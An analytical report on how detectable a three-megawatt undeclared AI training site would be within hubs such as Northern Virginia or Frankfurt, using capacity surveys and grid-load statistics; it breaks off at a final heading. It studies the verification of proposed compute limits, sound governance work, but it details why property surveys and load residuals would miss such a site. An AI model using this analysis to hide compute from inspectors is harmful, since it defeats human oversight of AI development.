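# How detectable a few megawatts of AI training would be inside a large data-center hub

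## The question and a three-megawatt test case

Developers train large artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers, which are buildings that house computers and their power and cooling equipment. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal parameters to improve its output. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The chips are expensive and come from a narrow supply chain, so several proposals for governing AI would limit the computing used in a training run and enforce the limit by tracking where the chips are.

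Such a scheme depends on a complete list of sites. An undeclared site is a computing facility that the rules require someone to report but nobody has. An inspector, who may work for a national regulator or a treaty body, must find such sites or establish that there are none. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) described two forms of the problem: chips in a building that nobody has declared as a data center, and chips in unreported rooms of a declared data center.

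Both forms can occur in a hub, a metropolitan area where many data centers are close together and share grid and fiber connections. Northern Virginia, Dallas, Phoenix, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Singapore are hubs. The finished data centers in each are together built to supply between several hundred and several thousand megawatts, so a site of three or four megawatts is small in any of them.

### Who would search, and under which rules

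The amount of computing in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that sets limits in FLOP. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored.

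A ban on training runs is hard to check without knowing where the chips are, so the draft adds a rule about hardware. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-center chip, would have to be in a declared facility. (An H100-equivalent is any hardware with the processing speed of one H100.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold is above what hobbyists own. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to go undeclared would also be too slow to break the ban quickly.

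States would have 120 days to locate their clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues assign most of this work to domestic authorities, who can require owners to report, review chip distributors' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centers. Intelligence agencies would also search, because a government might sabotage the search on its own territory. A domestic regulator may be able to demand a utility's meter records, but a foreign inspector looking for the same building would have only what the agreement and the host government make available, plus any information from satellites and informants.

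None of this is law, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is in force. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the company that provides it has extra duties. The Act does not ban training above that threshold, which applies to models, and it does not set up a register of chip clusters. So far, an inspector with a mandate to find every cluster above a given size has only been proposed.

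### Power and capacity

Watts measure the rate at which equipment uses energy. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, and a megawatt (MW) is a million. A site drawing one gigawatt (1,000 MW) uses as much electricity as about a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI computing. One megawatt is therefore enough for roughly a thousand homes.

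IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch AI says it is typically about 1.3 times IT power. Every check uses the same test site, which has 3 MW of IT power and so draws about 3.9 MW at the electricity meter. The site occupies a single building or part of one and uses about as much electricity as 3,900 homes.

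Live capacity is the IT power that finished data centers are built to supply, and load is the electricity they draw at a given time. The two differ because tenants fill their space gradually and rarely run everything at full power. A hall built for 3 MW and half in use draws 1.5 MW for its computers and about 2 MW at the meter, which includes cooling. Property-market surveys usually count IT capacity, so an inspector comparing one with a utility's load data has to correct for both unused capacity and cooling.

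Many companies rent space and power in a data center that someone else runs, an arrangement called colocation. Available capacity is the live colocation capacity that no tenant has leased. It roughly limits how much new equipment could move into a hub without new construction. The test site could be a separate building or a rented hall.

### Building the test site

An H100 draws about 1.3 kW, including its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and fans. Three megawatts would therefore run about 2,300 chips, 144 times the proposed registration threshold. At the 2025 price above, the chips would cost around $72 million, excluding the building and its cooling, so the buyer would be a company or a government.

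The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. No training run sustains that speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and the share of the maximum that a run achieves is its utilization. Scher and colleagues use 50 percent in their own sums and call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The test case uses 40 percent. It runs for 90 days, which is the longest gap the draft treaty allows between two updates of a state's chip register:

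2,300 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an entry updated in August 2026 on a very large data center in Memphis, Tennessee, estimates that the site's Nvidia B200 and B300 chips provide 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power. At that ratio, 3 MW supports about 3,500 H100-equivalents, which yield about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the same 90 days. Epoch AI rates chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists that speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, twice the 16-bit figure. The FLOP estimate assumes that the newer chips have the same two-to-one ratio.

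Both totals are approximate. If each H100 needed 1.5 kW, the site would hold 2,000 of them and the training compute would fall by about an eighth. Training entirely in 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would double it. With either change, a few megawatts over a few months would still deliver somewhere around 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What one site could train

For scale, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026 was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is uncertain because it rests on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Companies that publish nothing about their training may also have done much larger runs.

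| Amount of computing | Status | Time at the test site, H100s | Time with B200 and B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Proposed threshold for approval and monitoring | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposed ban | 13 days | 8 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act, in force | 127 days | 83 days |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4, estimate | 9 months | 6 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4, estimate | 17 years | 11 years |

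The last row is the best argument for leaving small sites alone. No one would continue a training run for 17 years, and an inspector worried only about runs on the scale of Grok 4 can concentrate on facilities many times larger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its verification scheme to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. The test site is at the lower edge of that definition.

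The test site could, however, exceed a low threshold. It would pass the proposed ban's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks and could reach seven times that limit in 90 days. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the computing used to train models that were near the best in August 2025. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The test site could match that in about 38 days. That figure counts only the final training run. A developer also needs data, skilled staff and many trial runs, so the comparison shows what the hardware permits but overstates what a new group would achieve with it.

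Better training methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for two and a half years, training a model as able as Grok 4 would take about a sixteenth of the operations, and the test site could supply them in 13 months. The drafters want to restrict AI research largely because the size of cluster worth finding would otherwise shrink every year. No one knows how well such restrictions would work. In any case, the three-megawatt site will probably matter more over time.

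A small site can also be one of several, because developers can divide a training run among sites with some loss of efficiency (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*). Ignoring that loss, matching Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 70 test sites with H100s, or 46 with the newer chips. Running 70 sites would be a large undertaking with many chances of discovery, but a search that can detect only large facilities would miss all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers if a well-resourced state is trying to cheat.

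The same two authors would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onward, because they doubt that inspectors can reliably detect secret data centers. But tracking misses chips that have already left the records. Isabel Juniewicz estimates in an April 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The test site needs only about one percent of the lower figure. If the records don't account for a site's chips, inspectors have to look for the building.

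Scher and colleagues, who propose that search, are uncertain how well it would work. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find but call the prospects at 1,000 "unclear". The test site's 2,300 chips fall between the two.

### The two questions

An inspector could start by looking for the test site in the hub's electricity load, since training a model requires power and the utility measures what it delivers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed energy monitoring as a way to find unauthorized data centers, but cautioned that smaller violations may call for more precise methods. In a hub drawing 1,000 MW, the test site would account for about 0.4 percent of the total. Whether an inspector could detect it depends on how much the total varies for ordinary reasons, such as a hot afternoon or a legitimate tenant switching on new servers,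 and on how close to the building the inspector can measure.

The answer also depends on the inspector's task. An inspector with a tip and an address may only need to confirm that one building draws 3.9 MW and that its owner cannot explain why. Certifying that a hub contains no undeclared site is far harder, because the inspector has to rule out every building that could hold one. A check that finds nothing supports that certification only if it would have detected a site of this size.

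The other question is whether a hub hides the site better than an isolated location would. In a hub, the test site sits among similar facilities, on a grid that already carries many similar loads. But the landlords, utility engineers and permit offices there deal with data centers every day, and any inspector would think to search the area. An isolated site has little to blend in with, and 3.9 MW may be a large share of what the local substation delivers. But an inspector would have to search a much larger territory to find it, and might have no reason to start in that district.

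## Establishing how much capacity each hub has

The test site's share of a hub's capacity depends on which total an inspector uses for the hub. Most published totals come from property consultancies, which advise data-center owners and tenants and count capacity to help them judge rents and shortages. Their totals for a single hub can differ by hundreds of megawatts, and for Northern Virginia by almost 3,000. Some of the difference arises because the firms choose to count different things, so an inspector has to know what a total includes before using it.

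### What a capacity count includes

Ownership makes the largest difference. *Global Data Center Supply Can't Keep Up with Demand* (2026), from the US property firm CBRE, gives a total of 4,182 MW for Northern Virginia in the first quarter of 2026. CBRE's longer survey of the same quarter, *Global Data Center Trends 2026* (2026), describes this total as wholesale capacity. Wholesale colocation means leasing large blocks of power to a few customers, usually 250 kW or more at a time according to CBRE's *Data Centre Industry Update* (2025). If the test site rented its space, it would be a wholesale tenant with twelve times that minimum. *Global Data Center Trends 2026* uses "wholesale" and "colocation" for the same figures, so it is unclear how much space let to small tenants those figures include.

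Neither term covers the data centers that companies build for themselves, which the property firms call self-builds. Many belong to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest computing operations, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *New hyperscaler capacity to outpace colocation in Europe* (Peck, 2026) reported a CBRE forecast that hyperscalers' self-builds in Europe would reach 4.2 GW in 2026. CBRE expects the whole European market to reach 13 GW by the end of the year, according to *AI-focused colocation signings quadruple in one year across Europe* (w.media, 2026). Counting only colocation would therefore miss about a third of Europe's capacity.

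The *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* from Knight Frank, a British consultancy, has a wider scope that includes colocation, self-builds and build-to-suit data centers, which a developer builds for one tenant. Its total is the better starting point for an inspector who doesn't know what kind of building to look for, but a colocation count is more useful when a tip concerns a rented hall.

Some surveys select by company instead. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets* covers only the data centers of 21 large cloud and internet companies. Northern Virginia and Dallas are among the leading locations on that measure, while Amsterdam and Singapore have fallen in the rankings over the past two years. This fits the property data, in which self-builds add far more to the American hubs than to Amsterdam. An inspector who adds a hyperscale total to a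 colocation total could count the same hall twice, because hyperscalers also rent colocation space.

Location is harder to establish, because neither CBRE nor Knight Frank defines the boundaries of the hubs in its survey. Knight Frank lists Northern Virginia as "Ashburn", the name of a single community in Loudoun County, but its total is much larger than CBRE's for the whole region, so the label presumably covers a wider area. The region is also spreading. CBRE's *Colocation Insights*, a page on Northern Virginia, mentions a one-gigawatt campus of 19 planned buildings in Stafford County, well south of Loudoun. Once complete, the campus would equal more than a fifth of the hub's present colocation capacity, so including Stafford in the hub would change its total far more than any single tenant would.

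An inspector also has to separate finished buildings from plans. Knight Frank counted 50 GW of "supply" in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in mid-2025 (Sandhu, 2025, *EMEA data centre market faces investment surge and capacity challenges*). Live IT capacity there was 11.3 GW, so most of that supply must have been unfinished projects. In Frankfurt, the property firm JLL counts 311 MW in development and another 687 MW planned (Thorpe, 2026, *EMEA data centre mid-year 2026 report*), which together would roughly double the hub's live capacity. In Singapore, the government's Economic Development Board has provisionally allocated 200 MW to four operators (EDB, 2026, *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre*). That 200 MW should not be counted as live capacity yet.

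The last thing to check is what the megawatts measure. Knight Frank counts IT capacity, so the matching figure for the test site is 3 MW, not 3.9. CBRE labels its inventory only in megawatts, but it quotes rents per kilowatt leased and vacancy as a share of inventory, which suggests that its inventory is also IT capacity, the quantity that tenants lease. Definitions can change within one document. A 2026 market summary by the Japanese bank MUFG has one chart of live capacity that includes self-builds and another that covers only colocation and excludes cooling, a difference given only in the footnotes.

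### The six hubs on two counts

The table compares CBRE's colocation figures with Knight Frank's forecasts for 2026, which include self-builds. The colocation figures are for the first quarter of 2026, except Phoenix's, which comes from a second-quarter release, CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Each share is 3 MW divided by the hub's total. The last column gives the difference between the two totals as a number of test sites.

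| Hub | Colocation (MW) | Test site's share | With self-builds (MW) | Test site's share | Difference, in test sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 4,182 | 0.07% | 7,117 | 0.04% | 978 |
| Dallas | 1,249 | 0.24% | 1,952 | 0.15% | 234 |
| Phoenix | 1,069 | 0.28% | 2,249 | 0.13% | 393 |
| Frankfurt | 1,222.5 | 0.25% | 1,035 | 0.29% | 63 |
| Singapore | 821 | 0.37% | 1,126 | 0.27% | 102 |
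| Amsterdam | 634 | 0.47% | 670 | 0.45% | 12 |

Only Northern Virginia is clearly a multi-gigawatt hub. Phoenix passes 2 GW if self-builds are included, but has barely half as much in colocation. Dallas is just below 2 GW with self-builds included, although Knight Frank expects it to reach 3,595 MW in 2027. Frankfurt and Singapore each have about 1 GW, and Amsterdam has about two-thirds of a gigawatt on either count. These differences are large for an inspector, because the test site's share of Amsterdam's capacity is seven times its share of Northern Virginia's on the colocation figures, and eleven times with self-builds included.

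Newer editions barely change the shares. By the second quarter of 2026, CBRE's figures had risen to 4,496.5 MW for Northern Virginia and 1,432.8 MW for Dallas, which lowers the test site's share of Dallas from 0.24 to 0.21 percent. *KI-Boom verändert europäische Rechenzentrumslandschaft* (Weber and Williams, 2026), a German-language release on how AI is changing the European market, gives JLL's latest figures as 970 MW for Frankfurt and 611 MW for Amsterdam. The test site's shares of those hubs are 0.31 and 0.49 percent.

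Knight Frank's figures for 2026 include buildings that were unfinished when the firm made its forecast. Its foreword puts new capacity over two years at 33 GW worldwide, which matches the difference between its global totals for 2025 and 2027, so each annual figure appears to describe the end of the year. A first-quarter count should then fall between the figures for 2025 and 2026. CBRE's 634 MW for Amsterdam falls between Knight Frank's 582 MW for 2025 and 670 MW for 2026, so the close match there may be partly due to the dates. Even so, CBRE's figure differs from the nearer Knight Frank figure by 36 MW, equivalent to 12 test sites.

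### Singapore's official total

In a written answer to Parliament, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information put the country's data-center capacity at more than 1.4 GW in over 70 cloud, enterprise and colocation facilities (MDDI, 2026). An enterprise facility is one that a company such as a bank runs for its own use. The test site would make up about 0.21 percent of the 1.4 GW.

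Singapore is a useful check on the private surveys because the hub and the country share the same boundary. Knight Frank lists Johor, the neighboring data-center region in Malaysia, separately. Even so, totals for Singapore range from 821 MW for colocation to more than 1,400 MW in the official answer. The official total is at least 274 MW above Knight Frank's and may include enterprise sites that Knight Frank leaves out.

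The government's and Knight Frank's figures may also measure different things. If the government's 1.4 GW includes cooling and electrical losses at the test case's ratio of 1.3, the computing equipment accounts for about 1,080 MW, close to Knight Frank's 1,126 MW. However, EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third* calls the 1.4 GW "computing capacity", which suggests that it covers only IT power. The parliamentary answer does not settle this, so an inspector would have to ask the ministry.

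Official totals can also be too imprecise. The government used the figure of 1.4 GW when it launched its plan for greener data centers, and in February 2026 it still said that capacity "exceeds 1.4 gigawatts". If that means anything from 1.4 to 1.5 GW, the uncertainty equals the capacity of 33 test sites.

### How far the surveys differ

Two firms' estimates of colocation capacity in the same hub can differ widely. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) gives Northern Virginia 5,574 MW of colocation in mid-2025. CBRE's *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026) gives only 4,039.6 MW half a year later, despite further construction. The difference of 1,534 MW equals 511 test sites. JLL may include small leases that a wholesale count leaves out, or draw a wider boundary, or both.

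JLL's colocation figure is higher than Knight Frank's 2025 total of 5,389 MW, which includes self-builds. The same is true in Dallas, where JLL counted 1,539 MW of colocation in mid-2025 and Knight Frank gives a total of 1,528 MW for the year. Colocation is only part of the total, so the firms must be using different boundaries or definitions.

An inspector cannot correct for this by scaling one firm's figures up or down. JLL's total is well above CBRE's for Northern Virginia but well below it for Frankfurt, so scaling JLL's figures down to match CBRE's in Virginia would widen the gap in Frankfurt.

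National totals vary at least as much. JLL put Germany's IT capacity at 1.3 GW, according to Asset Physics' *JLL study*. Four metropolitan areas account for nearly all of it: Frankfurt with 997 MW, Berlin with 136, Munich with 102, and Cologne and Düsseldorf with 55 between them. JLL's total therefore seems to leave out data centers in the rest of the country. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, put US capacity in 2024 at 48 GW, 16 times Germany's, according to Euro Security's *BITKOM*. That implies 3 GW for Germany, more than twice JLL's figure.

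*Germany's Data Center Landscape in Numbers*, from the federal trade and investment agency GTAI, gives 2,330 MW for 2030, which is less than Bitkom's estimate of what Germany already has. JLL's and Bitkom's estimates differ by about 1.7 GW, and part of the difference is probably smaller or privately owned facilities outside the main cities. An inspector has reason to look for those facilities, while someone compiling a survey for tenants in Frankfurt has little.

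### Why Frankfurt's colocation count exceeds the wider total

The table's figures conflict most clearly for Frankfurt. Knight Frank's total includes colocation and self-builds, so it should be at least as large as any count of colocation alone, but it is 187.5 MW smaller than CBRE's. Earlier figures help narrow down the cause. Estates Gazette's *Demand for European data centres fuels sector activity* gives CBRE's count for early 2024, and CBRE's *Frankfurt Becomes a 1GW Data Centre Market, Narrowing the Gap with London* (2025) gives the figure for the second quarter of 2025. JLL's *Adressing rising demand while navigating regulation, location and energy challenges*, an article on the German market, gives JLL's count for early 2024.

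| Period | CBRE, colocation (MW) | JLL (MW) | Knight Frank, with self-builds (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 874 | 745 | – |
| 2025 | 1,020 (second quarter) | – | 868 |
| 2026 | 1,222.5 (first quarter) | 970 (midyear) | 1,035 (forecast) |

The conflict seems to come from a lasting difference in method, because timing cannot explain it. CBRE's mid-2025 count was already 152 MW above Knight Frank's figure for that year. CBRE's figure was about 1.18 times Knight Frank's in both years, and 1.17 times JLL's in early 2024. If one firm had merely added a large building earlier than another, the ratio should have moved back toward one.

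The firms most likely differ in the area they cover. According to CBRE, developers keep planning projects farther from the city, up to 40 kilometers away. Structure Research's *Frankfurt DCAI Report 2025* (2025) also describes the Frankfurt market's boundaries as expanding. For Europe as a whole, Weber and Williams put the average distance between a major hub and the hyperscale projects completed from 2022 to 2025 at 46 kilometers. A firm that covers only a small area around Frankfurt could therefore include self-builds in its definition but find few of them, while a firm that covers a wider area would count more colocation.

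The Europe-wide totals fit this explanation. CBRE forecasts 13 GW of total European capacity in 2026 and Knight Frank forecasts 12.4 GW, a difference of about 5 percent. Their Frankfurt figures differ by 18 percent, even though one firm leaves out self-builds. The firms seem to agree roughly on Europe's total capacity but disagree on how much of it belongs to Frankfurt.

Different boundaries cannot fully explain the gap between the firms' figures. Both firms cover 13 of the same cities and regions, and in four of them (Frankfurt, Sydney, Querétaro in Mexico and Hong Kong) CBRE's colocation count is above Knight Frank's wider total for 2026. Hong Kong's territory leaves little room for different boundaries, yet CBRE reports 687 MW there and Knight Frank 645 MW. The firms may also disagree on when a hall becomes live. A firm that counts a hall when the builders finish will report more capacity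 than one that waits for the grid connection or the tenant's equipment.

Empty space can explain only part of the gap in Frankfurt. CBRE reports a vacancy rate of 5 percent, or about 61 MW. Even if Knight Frank had left out every unleased hall, more than 120 MW would remain unexplained. Halls that have a tenant but not yet full power could make up some of the rest. When a firm starts counting a single large project can also affect its total. The directory entry *FRA5* describes a data center with 54 MW of IT capacity in halls of 9 MW each, still in development. A firm that counted it as live too early would add the equivalent of 18 test sites.

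Most of the other recent figures for Frankfurt are just below 1 GW. The same directory entry quotes 981 MW from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield for June 2026, and MUFG describes the hub as nearing 1 GW. CBRE's count is therefore the outlier, though the others could all be too low if they use the same narrow boundary. If CBRE's figure is right, Frankfurt's total must be even higher once self-builds are included. With the average European share of self-builds, it would be around 1.8 GW, but hyperscalers now build at a distance, which suggests a smaller addition. To settle the matter, an inspector would have to compare both firms' lists of buildings line by line.

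### The source of the 745 MW figure

Some descriptions of Frankfurt still use the much lower figure of 745 MW. *Frankfurt* (Nikitin, 2026), an April 2026 article for an engineering company, gives it as the hub's current live capacity, with another 542 MW under construction and 383 MW in planning. Nikitin attributes the 745 MW figure to JLL's 2025 report, but all three numbers match those in JLL's article on the German market, which discusses leasing in the first quarter of 2024. The figure was therefore about two years old when Nikitin repeated it. He also writes that Frankfurt had passed one gigawatt by mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with 745 MW.

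JLL's newer count is 225 MW higher, which equals the capacity of 75 test sites. An inspector who used the old figure would put the test site's share of Frankfurt's capacity at 0.40 percent instead of 0.31. The error is easy to miss because the old figure came from a respected firm. The figures for projects under construction and in planning help to date a total like this one, since they change with every edition and are unlikely to match by chance.

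JLL's own figures are not entirely consistent either. Asset Physics reported 997 MW for Frankfurt from a JLL study based on first-quarter 2026 data, but JLL's midyear figure was 970 MW. That is a drop of 27 MW, equal to nine test sites, even though Thorpe counted 45 MW of new capacity in Frankfurt during the first half of the year. JLL may have revised its list of buildings or used a different one for the German study.

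Published capacity figures can also contain misprints. CBRE's second-quarter release gives the combined supply of its eight main North American markets as "10.9 megawatts", but the eight entries in the release add up to about 10,903 MW, which matches the total in *State of the Market*, CBRE's full report for the same period. An error of a factor of a thousand is obvious in a continental total, but a copying error of 5 or 10 MW in one building's entry would probably go unnoticed, even though it would be larger than the test site.

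### Using a total to look for a missing site

These counts are good enough to establish scale. CBRE's colocation figure for Northern Virginia equals nearly 1,400 test sites, and the figure for Amsterdam equals about 211. An inspector can use them to plan a search and to judge how sensitive each later check has to be. They could also expose a large omission. If the owners in Amsterdam declared a total of only 400 MW, roughly a third of the hub would be missing by every count.

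Hub totals are not accurate enough for an inspector to find the test site by subtracting the capacity of every declared site and attributing the remainder to undeclared sites. The combined error in the hub total and the declared sum would have to stay below 3 MW, which requires an accuracy better than 0.5 percent in Amsterdam and better than 0.1 percent in Northern Virginia. The two main surveys differ by 6 percent in Amsterdam and 70 percent in Northern Virginia. CBRE reports its figures to a tenth of a megawatt, but that precision applies only to the sum of its own list, which may be incomplete.

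Even a more careful survey would not solve the problem. If the test site rents a hall in a known data center, the survey already counts the hall's 3 MW as live capacity, and the total stays the same whether the tenant trains an AI model, runs a payroll system or leaves the hall empty. If the landlord declared the whole building without knowing what the tenant was doing, subtracting declared capacity from the surveyed total would leave no remainder.

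If the owner has put the chips in a former warehouse that was never offered to data-center tenants, the surveyors have no reason to include it. Its 3 MW is then missing from both the hub's total and the declared total, so subtracting one from the other again leaves nothing. The remainder would reveal a site only if the surveyors had found a building that the authorities did not know about. In that case, the useful evidence would be the building's survey entry, with its address and operator, which the inspector could compare directly with the declarations.

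Measuring electricity load avoids one of these difficulties. A warehouse full of chips does not add to the capacity counted in a property survey, but if it draws grid power, it adds 3.9 MW to the load the utility delivers. A hall that goes from empty to fully used adds the same amount.

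## Testing whether the regional load can show the site

When the test site starts training, it adds 3.9 MW to the load on the surrounding grid until the run ends. An inspector could look for that increase in load records without entering a building or asking a landlord for anything. Public load records exist for all six hubs, but grid operators compile them to balance supply and demand, and most cover areas much larger than the hubs.

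### Which load series are public

PJM Interconnection operates the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, and divides it into zones. Northern Virginia is in the Dominion zone, which covers most of Virginia and is named after the utility Dominion Energy. PJM calculates hourly loads for its regions from raw readings of grid equipment and posts them every Tuesday and Friday, with a warning that they are approximate. Dominion Energy also reports hourly loads so that PJM can bill electricity suppliers. It sends PJM the first figures two business days later, using both actual and estimated meter readings, according to its *Hourly Energy Settlement*.

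The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistics agency, runs an hourly grid monitor. EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) uses data from that monitor to put the Dominion zone's peak load at 23,905 MW in the summer of 2025 and 25,413 MW the following winter.

Similar records exist for the other hubs. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, publishes hourly loads for eight weather zones, and Dallas is in the North Central zone. EIA publishes hourly data for Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, the two utilities that serve most of Phoenix. Germany's figures cover the whole country and the areas of its four transmission operators, none of which matches Frankfurt. The Dutch and Singaporean figures are national, but Singapore's hub is the whole country.

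| Hub | Area of the load series | Interval | Peak load (MW) | Test site's share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Dominion zone | 1 hour | 25,413 | 0.015% |
| Dallas | ERCOT North Central zone | 1 hour | about 25,000 | 0.016% |
| Phoenix | Each of two utilities | 1 hour | about 8,000 each | 0.05% |
| Frankfurt | Germany | 15 minutes | about 75,000 | 0.005% |
| Amsterdam | Netherlands | 15 minutes | about 20,000 | 0.02% |
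| Singapore | Singapore | 30 minutes | about 8,000 | 0.05% |

The peak loads given for regions outside Virginia are rounded and indicate only the scale. Amsterdam's small capacity helps an inspector little, because the only public load series covers the whole country. The site would make up the largest share of peak load in Singapore and Phoenix, at about one part in 2,000.

### The test for a step

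Load rises and falls for many reasons, so an inspector has to remove the predictable part before looking for a step. PJM has a model that can predict this part. According to PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026), the model has a separate equation for each hour of the day in each zone. The inputs include temperature, humidity, wind, cloud cover, the day of the week, holidays and measures of the local economy. Subtracting the model's figure from the actual load leaves the residual. An inspector could rebuild much of the model, because PJM's web page *Load Forecast Development Process* offers the coefficients for download.

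The test compares the average residual over n days before a suspected start date with the average over n days after it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the daily residual, a measure of how far a typical day is from the average. If the days are independent, the average of n days has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between the two averages has one of σ√(2/n). Dividing a step of d megawatts by that figure gives the test statistic:

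z = d × √(n/2) / σ

A common threshold is z = 3. If the residuals follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a rise that large about once in 740 tests. With d = 3.9 and z = 3, the number of days needed on each side is about 1.18 × σ².

| σ (MW) | Days needed on each side | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 | 90 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 470 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 8 |
| 100 | 12,000 | 32 |
| 200 | 47,000 | 130 |
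| 300 | 107,000 | 290 |

The number of days needed for detection grows with the square of σ, so a residual ten times as large requires a hundred times as many days. A run at the test site lasts 90 days, and detecting it within that time requires a σ of 8.7 MW or less, about 0.03 percent of the Dominion zone's winter peak. Even unlimited data from before the site opened would raise that limit only to about 12 MW.

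These figures are optimistic. A site that produces z = 3 on average will fall below the threshold half the time, because random variation lowers the measured value as often as it raises it. Detecting the site nine times out of ten takes about twice as many days. Because the test misses half of all such sites, a negative result is also weak support for certifying that a hub has none.

The inspector also rarely knows the start date. Testing every day of the year as a possible start makes a false alarm much more likely. The threshold therefore has to be higher than 3, which again increases the number of days needed.

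### Estimating the residual in Virginia

PJM publishes plots of its models' residuals for the hour ending at 6 p.m., but the test needs the variation in whole days. PJM's day-ahead forecast errors are a rough substitute. In July 2026, the average error was 1.60 percent over all hours and 1.77 percent at the daily peak (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). In June, it was 1.63 and 2.09 percent (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). The average over all hours was no smaller in cooler months, at 1.76 percent in February (Smith and Kimmel) and 1.75 percent in March (Smoker and Kimmel).

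These errors are for all of PJM. If the Dominion zone has the same average error of 1.6 percent, and its average load is two-thirds of its summer peak, or about 16,000 MW, then its average error is 256 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation (σ) is about a quarter larger than the average error, or about 320 MW.

That is probably too high for this test. A day-ahead forecast includes mistakes about tomorrow's weather, whereas the inspector works with weather records. Averaging 24 hours into a day also cancels some of the error. But errors in different PJM zones partly offset one another, so a single zone should have a larger percentage error than the whole region. A daily σ between 100 and 300 MW is a reasonable guess. If days are independent, the inspector would then need between 32 and 290 years of data on each side of the start date. The more hopeful example, a σ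 of 20 MW, would require a model accurate to within about 0.1 percent of the load.

Weather makes such accuracy hard to reach. The forecasting company Itron studied the Delmarva zone, on the coast east of Washington, in its *2022 PJM Model Review* (2022). Its equations show that four extra degrees Fahrenheit on an August afternoon added about 290 MW to the zone's load. At that rate, an error of a twentieth of a degree changes the expected load by almost as much as the test site draws. PJM represents the Dominion zone's weather with the average of three stations, in Norfolk, Richmond and the Washington area, so the temperature customers experience will often differ from the model's by far more than a twentieth of a degree.

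Some weather effects are also hard to model. Smoker and Kimmel report that demand on July 15 and 16, 2026, was lower than PJM had forecast because the air was cooler and smoky. They list seven days that month when the forecast missed the peak by more than 3 percent. In the Dominion zone, 3 percent of the summer peak is about 717 MW, or the load of 184 test sites.

### Days that are not independent

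The formula assumes that each day's residual is independent of the previous day's, but real residuals tend to persist. The smoke over PJM lasted at least two days, and a factory that closes can lower the load for months. Statisticians call this persistence autocorrelation and measure it with a coefficient, ρ, which is zero when the residuals are independent and approaches one as each day's residual becomes more like the last.

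In the simplest model, where each day's residual depends directly on only the previous day's, n days carry about as much information as n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent days. If ρ is 0.5, three days count as one independent day. With a σ of 20 MW, the inspector then needs about 1,400 days on each side instead of 470. If ρ is 0.8, nine days count as one, and the inspector needs nearly 12 years on each side. These values of ρ are only examples, but any positive value lengthens the test.

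PJM's method of handling persistent errors could also hide the site. Its zone models can include terms that raise or lower the expected load throughout a chosen period. PJM uses them to capture abnormal events that the other inputs leave in the residual. Such a term has the same shape as the step from a new computing site, so one added for the right period could absorb the site's 3.9 MW. PJM also publishes residuals from before it adds these terms. Those residuals would keep the site's step, but also every other abnormal period that the terms had removed.

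### Growth measured in days

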